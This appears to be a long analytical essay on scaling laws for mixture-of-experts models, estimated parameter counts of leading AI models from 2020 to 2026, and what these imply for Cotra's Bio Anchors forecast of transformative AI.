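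*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, recommends increasing data in step with active parameters and concludes that extra experts mainly shift the error curve without changing how steeply it falls. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds that total parameters predict performance better than active parameters do. A formula using total parameters and sparsity explained 98.3% of the variation between its models, compared with 94.4% for one using active parameters and sparsity. In its fitted law, increasing total parameters tenfold reduces the error by about 11%.

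Real training runs don't closely follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter for either total or active parameters. A.X K2, a Korean model described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), has 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters. It was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, or 12 per total parameter and about 260 per active parameter. The rule fits the total count much better, but this could be a coincidence, since developers often train on extra text to improve a model that takes little compute to run.

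The equations from the two large experiments also give different answers. Sarkar and colleagues fitted nearly the same equation as Abnar and colleagues, with an extra term for the size of the experts. Each equation can be used to calculate the amount of training text at which a little more compute would help equally whether it went to more text or a larger model. For large models, this amount depends mostly on active parameters in Abnar and colleagues' equation and on total parameters in Sarkar and colleagues'.

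| Rule for training data | Tokens for 1e12 total parameters | Tokens for 4e16 total parameters | Training compute for 4e16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues' formula | 3.5e11 | 2.5e13 | 2e29 FLOP |
| Sarkar and colleagues' formula | 2.4e12 | 5e14 | 4e30 FLOP |
| 20 tokens per active parameter | 6.4e11 | 2.5e16 | 2e32 FLOP |
| 20 tokens per total parameter | 2e13 | 8e17 | 6e33 FLOP |

These figures assume that 3.2% of the parameters are active and that training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model. With the same assumptions, Cotra's 3e14 parameters and 20 tokens per parameter give about 4.5e31 FLOP.

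The four rules differ by a factor of about 60 for the smaller model and 30,000 for the larger one. The larger gap comes mostly from extrapolating the formulas far beyond the experiments. The largest model used to fit Sarkar and colleagues' formula had 79 billion parameters, about 500,000 times fewer than 4e16. Even at 98% sparsity, which Abnar and colleagues had held back as a test, their formula explained only 68% of the variation, compared with 99% in the data used to fit it.

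### How far the ratio can be repaired

The simplest fix is to replace 30 with a ratio taken from current sparse models. This gives the right number of stored parameters if the model keeps the same proportions as it grows, which it may not. The survey describes an experimental design that picks from more than a million tiny experts, which could push the ratio far below 0.26. Beyond some point, according to the survey, choosing experts and moving their data takes more time than skipping the arithmetic saves. Storing 4e16 parameters at two bytes each would take 80,000 terabytes.

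A forecaster could instead count only active parameters. The ratio of compute to active parameters is much more stable, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token for both sparse and dense models. At four tokens a second, 1e16 FLOP per subjective second always corresponds to about 1.25e15 active parameters. But this count leaves out the idle parameters, which the experiments show to be useful, so an ordinary data law based on it would underestimate how much text a sparse model can benefit from.

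Clark and colleagues' effective parameter count would solve both problems if researchers knew how to calculate it for a very large model. The later formulas can similarly be used to estimate the size of the dense model that would have the same error on the same text. For a model with 1e12 total and 3.2e10 active parameters, Sarkar and colleagues' formula gives a dense model with about 1.7e11 parameters, which is plausible. Abnar and colleagues' formula gives about 4e12, which would mean that the model performs better with most of its parameters idle than it would using all of them.

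At 4e16 total parameters, both results are hard to believe. Sarkar and colleagues' formula makes the sparse model equivalent to a dense one with about 4e14 parameters, fewer than the sparse model uses for a single token. By Abnar and colleagues' formula, no dense model could match it. Both results come from the term that depends only on sparsity, c ÷ (1 − S)^λ. The fitted λ is about −0.17 in Abnar and colleagues' study, so sparsity lowers the error by an amount that doesn't shrink as models grow. In Sarkar and colleagues' study λ is about 0.12, so sparsity raises the error instead. This difference hardly matters for small models, where other terms dominate, but it determines the result at brain size.

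The ratio can therefore be corrected for models close in size to those researchers have tested, but not yet for a model thousands of times larger. For a model that large, a forecaster has to estimate computation and storage separately and say which estimate is based on the brain.

That choice can also lower the estimate. Suppose a developer matches the brain's number of synapses instead of its computation, using 3e14 total parameters, of which 3.2% are active. At four tokens a second, the model would need about 8e13 FLOP per subjective second, 130 times less than Cotra's estimate and slightly below Byrnes's upper bound of 1e14. Training it on 20 tokens per total parameter would take about 3.5e29 FLOP, compared with 1.1e31 for a dense model of the same size. Whether the sparse model could do a person's work would depend on how much reasoning it could do with about 1e13 parameters active at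 a time.

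## Parameter counts of leading models from 2020 to 2026

No developer has published a model with close to 3e14 parameters, Cotra's median. The largest model that anyone can download, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, just under 1% of that. The leading closed models, which customers can use but not download, may have around 10 trillion, but most of their developers keep the numbers secret.

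In the table, "disclosed" means the developer published the figure or the developer's head stated it in public. "Estimated" means outsiders calculated it from evidence such as prices or test scores. "Rumoured" means it comes from leaks or informed guesses in online discussions.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share of 3e14 | Status of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
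| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | all | 0.06% | Disclosed |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | all | 0.18% | Disclosed |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | about 225 billion (rumoured) | 0.6% | Estimated |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 200 billion | unpublished | 0.07% | Estimated |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion | unpublished | 0.13% | Estimated |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | all | 0.14% | Disclosed |
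| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.22% | Disclosed |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 0.35% | Disclosed |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 3 trillion | unpublished | 1% | Disclosed |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 0.23% | Disclosed |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | unpublished | 1.8% | Estimated |
| By April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | unpublished | 3.2% | Estimated |
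| First half of 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 0.53% | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos | 10 trillion | 0.8 to 1.3 trillion (rumoured) | 3.3% | Rumoured |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 50 billion (estimated) | 0.93% | Disclosed |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 0.33% | Disclosed |
| November 2026 | K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 0.13% | Disclosed |

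The disclosed figures are reliable apart from rounding. In *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, 刘 (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an October 2026 update of Kimi K3, has 3 trillion parameters and is still the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion.

Among the models with published sizes, total parameters have risen while active parameters have fallen. GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B are dense, so they use every parameter for every token. The largest open models since then are mixtures of experts, which use only a few per cent of their parameters for each token. According to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026), Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, or about 5% of its total. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according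 to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). If nearly all its parameters belong to experts, about 50 billion expert parameters are active at a time, in addition to the parameters that every token uses.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many for each token. At human reading speed, it uses about 4e11 FLOP per subjective second, 1/25,000 of Cotra's estimate of 1e16.

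### How outsiders estimate the size of closed models

GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI did not disclose, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Since then, outsiders have estimated parameter counts from indirect evidence.

A model's speed and price provide some evidence of its size. To generate a token, a chip has to read the parameters it uses from memory, so a smaller model usually runs faster and costs less. By late 2024 OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens a second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The original GPT-4 cost $60. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used a model of serving costs to estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion parameters, within a factor of two. Erdil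 guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive. If a company lowered its price by cutting its profit margin, this method would make its model look smaller.

A second method uses Li's test of obscure facts. The share of questions that open models answer correctly rises with the logarithm of their size, so Li could estimate a closed model's size from its score. GPT-5.5 answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, according to Alan D. Thompson, who tracks model sizes. That implies about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 68% correctly, which implies 5.3 trillion. The estimates are very sensitive to the score. Judging by these two models, each additional percentage point adds about 17% to the estimated size. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also an extrapolation, since it is about six times the size of the largest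 open model Li used for calibration, which had 1.6 trillion parameters.

The critique *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show* accepts that the relationship generally holds but argues that it is weaker than claimed. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store more knowledge per parameter when each fact appears more often in training, so a closed model trained unusually thoroughly could look larger than it is.

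Some forum writers instead estimate size from hardware, since a model runs most efficiently if it fits in the memory of one group of closely connected chips. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thought that an OpenAI model code-named Spud would run on Nvidia racks with 14 or 20 terabytes of memory, and guessed that it had 6 to 7 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill up to half of the smaller rack's memory and leave room for the text it is working on. The same reasoning gave about 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, which could use larger groups of Google's chips. This method estimates what size would be convenient to run, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of the model itself.

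The commenter estimated active parameters by assuming that closed models still use about one-eighth of their parameters per token, as GPT-4 reportedly did. Another reader asked why they would, when Kimi K2 uses about one in 30. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 1.25 trillion active if it used one in eight and about 330 billion if it used one in 30, so its computation per token is uncertain by a factor of nearly four even if the total parameter count is right.

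### Why models stopped growing after GPT-4

OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in two years, and GPT-4 was about ten times larger than GPT-3. Erdil calculated that if this trend had continued, leading models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, they had shrunk about tenfold by then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had foreseen something like this in April 2023, when he compared the race for parameters to the one for faster processor clocks, which chipmakers eventually abandoned.

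One cause was the Chinchilla result, which led developers to train smaller models on more text for a given amount of compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 1.7 per parameter. The wiki page *List of large language models* gives 768 billion tokens for PaLM, which is 1.4 per parameter. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, PaLM's training compute of 2.5e24 FLOP would have suited a model with about 144 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of its actual size. Erdil points out that this shift could shrink models only once. After developers correct the ratio, more compute again calls for larger models.

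The cost of serving users had a more lasting effect. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model, so serving takes more computation in total once users have put about three times as many tokens through the model as it trained on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point after about 100 trillion. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, handled 164 trillion tokens in one week of October 2026, 刘 reports.

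Suppose a company expects its model to process 100 trillion tokens for users. A dense model with 400 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens takes 1.9e25 FLOP to train and 8e25 to serve. If a model half that size could match it by training on three times as much text, training would take 2.9e25 FLOP but serving only 4e25. The total falls from 9.9e25 to 6.9e25, although the smaller model uses training compute less efficiently. Meta made a similar choice with its 70-billion-parameter Llama models, training Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion.

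Developers also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. They can train the small model on text the large one generates, or train it to match the large model's probabilities for each possible next word. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both distilled from larger models.

Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, makes small models weaker evidence against Cotra's estimate than they appear. A distilled model with 200 billion parameters shows that 200 billion are enough to store and use a skill, but learning the skill in the first place may have required a much larger model. Cotra's estimate of 3e14 parameters is the size of a model during training, so the teacher's size is the better comparison, but companies do not always release the teacher.

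Reasoning gave developers another use for computation. A model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees has to generate text much faster than a person reads, which favours a small model. Reasoning also brought large gains in ability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason.

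*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) directly compares the reasoning of two models that share a basic design but differ in size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion. With a larger budget of thinking tokens, Flash got results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tests, but it had less factual knowledge and still did worse on the most difficult tasks that required acting over many steps.

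Erdil's last reason was synthetic text, which models generate to train other models. Total training compute can rise without a larger model or more training text if a developer uses a lot of computation to produce each training token, as when AlphaGo learned from games it played against itself.

### Growth since 2025

Sizes have risen again. The largest open model had 405 billion parameters in July 2024, 1.04 trillion in July 2025 and 2.8 trillion in July 2026, a sevenfold increase in two years. Mistral's flagship grew from 675 billion in December 2025 (Mistral, 2025) to 1 trillion in October 2026. If the estimates for closed models are roughly right, the largest grew from about 400 billion in 2024 to between 5 and 10 trillion in 2026, though the earlier and later figures come from different methods. Elon Musk said xAI's Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or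 Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*.

Erdil had predicted this in December 2024, when he gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. He expected better chips to make larger models affordable, and thought that small models would lose coherence in long chains of reasoning. Mixture-of-experts designs also make large models cheaper to run.

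He gave a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. He estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters could run on 2024 hardware at $3,000 per million tokens. At four tokens a second, an hour's output of 14,400 tokens would cost about $43. Hidden reasoning could multiply that cost several times, making the model about as expensive as a skilled person. He guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and long reasoning would be better value. Cotra's median is three times as large as the 100-trillion-parameter model.

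Training a model with 3e14 parameters is even further out of reach than running one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training used 6.6e25 FLOP, but labels the figure speculative. By the Chinchilla rule, that is the optimal amount of compute for a dense model with about 740 billion parameters. The 3e14-parameter model would need about 160,000 times as much.

When models might reach 3e14 parameters depends on which period the forecaster extrapolates from. If the largest open models keep growing as fast as they did from 2024 to 2026, they will reach it in 2031. At the average rate since GPT-3, which includes the years when sizes fell, they will reach it around the end of 2036. According to a reader's comment on *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov estimates that a model will come close much sooner, with 240 trillion parameters in 2028.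 Nesov replied that the total parameter count shouldn't directly affect a very sparse model's ability, and that he preferred to compare models by effective compute.

Recent open models support him on this point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 31 times as much training compute as GPT-3 (about 1e25 FLOP, up from 3.2e23) but has fewer active parameters. All the extra compute went into training on more text, which grew 110-fold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter and 670 per active one. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per total parameter.

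Developers have also improved models without making them larger. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3's score on an internal test of long programming tasks rose from 56% to 61% after much more reinforcement learning. Mistral reports that three weeks of extra reinforcement learning raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's new model, with 8 or 16 billion active parameters, performed about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion, when compared before their final stage of training.

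### What models of this size can do

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

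A proof is an unusual kind of work because a computer can check each step for the model. The Remote Labor Index is closer to the remote work that Cotra imagined a virtual human doing. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

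Anthropic has not published the size of the models behind these results. Estimates for other leading models of 2026 are all far below Cotra's median. The top of Li's range for GPT-5.5, 28.7 trillion parameters, is less than a tenth of it. Unless Anthropic's models are much larger than any of these estimates, models a tenth of the median size or smaller can do a great deal of expert work.

Open models provide stronger evidence because their sizes are known. Epoch AI finds that in 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. If GPT-5.5 really has six times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its extra size and everything else OpenAI does better have together given it only a short lead. The lead may be short partly because developers of open models can train them on text generated by closed ones.

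The gap looks wider on some tests. FrontierCode 2.0 measures how often a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Mistral Large 4 scored 19.7%, the best of six open models in Mistral's comparison, while Anthropic reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores varied little with size among the open models. Kimi K3, with nearly three times as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, scored 17.3%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 19.3%.

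Size seems to matter more for knowledge and difficult science. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters came first or second among open models on most tests of programming and multi-step tasks. It did worse at recalling facts and was far behind the leaders on CritPt, a test of advanced scientific problems. Similarly, the smaller of DeepSeek's two models made up for its size on reasoning but not on knowledge. A remote worker can look up facts, so weak recall is less of an obstacle to a transformative model than weak scientific reasoning.

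### The missing economic effect

Cotra estimated the size of a model that would raise economic growth tenfold, to around 32% a year. No large economy is growing at anything like that rate, so the success of much smaller models at expert tasks does not refute the estimate.

A defender of the estimate could say that current models still lack abilities that come with size. Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on fewer than half of the freelance projects, and a company can't replace a worker with a model that fails more often than it succeeds. Freelance projects also have written instructions and an end point, while many jobs require learning a company's habits over months. Cotra suspected that this kind of learning needs a large model.

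Recent rapid progress counts against that defence. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, although no developer is known to have come near a brain-sized model in that time. If size were the main obstacle, scores should have levelled off while models remained at a few per cent of the median. They may still level off before reaching 100%, but there is no sign of that yet.

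Slow economic growth is also weak evidence that models are too small. Companies need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, and the models that do best on the index are only weeks or months old. A model could be capable enough to transform the economy well before the statistics showed it. The delay could also last because models lack some ability unrelated to size, such as reliable memory, in which case a model with 3e14 parameters would not help.

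### Alexander's explanation of the late forecast

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress for her forecast of around 2050, which now seems too late. He thinks the choice of anchor made little difference. Her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date.

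In 2023 Tom Davidson published a later version of the model that added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data and found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation. With Epoch AI's growth figures, Davidson's model gave 2030.

Alexander traces the error to the image classifier study that Cotra relied on. Later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and fast on hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019, whereas improving the best AI models is hard. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra in 2022 for giving such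 rates a single value. Alexander thinks a range of values might have shown how much her forecast depended on them. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecast.

To test whether growth or model size matters more, one can calculate when effective compute, starting from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020, would reach the medium-horizon median of 3e34. Making the model 100 times smaller lowers that target by a factor of about 10,000.

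| Size of the transformative model | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3e14 parameters | 2040 | 2031 |
| 3e12 parameters | 2033 | 2027 |

The dates are earlier than Cotra's, partly because the calculation uses a single anchor and assumes constant growth. Correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by nine years. Making the model 100 times smaller brings it forward by seven years at the growth rate Cotra expected, but only four at the actual rate. If 3e12 parameters turn out to be enough, Alexander is therefore right that growth was the larger error, but the hundredfold error in size would not be negligible. His argument that the anchors cancel out does not apply to that error, because overestimating the size of the brain-sized model would raise the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors together.

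Parameter counts can't cleanly separate the two errors, because algorithmic progress often means that a smaller model can match a larger one's ability. If algorithms became 730 times more efficient between 2020 and 2026, and the whole saving went into smaller models, Cotra's median would fall 27-fold, to about 11 trillion parameters, which is close to the estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos. On these assumptions, her estimate for 2020 could have been right, and the largest closed models would now be about the size she would expect of a transformative model.

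This fits Alexander's account but supports it only modestly. Better data and training methods surely produced some of the saving without making models smaller, so her updated median should be higher than 11 trillion. The middle two-thirds of her original distribution runs from about 3 trillion to 30,000 trillion parameters, which already includes the estimated sizes of the largest closed models. Even if one of them proved transformative, its size would not show that her distribution was wrong.
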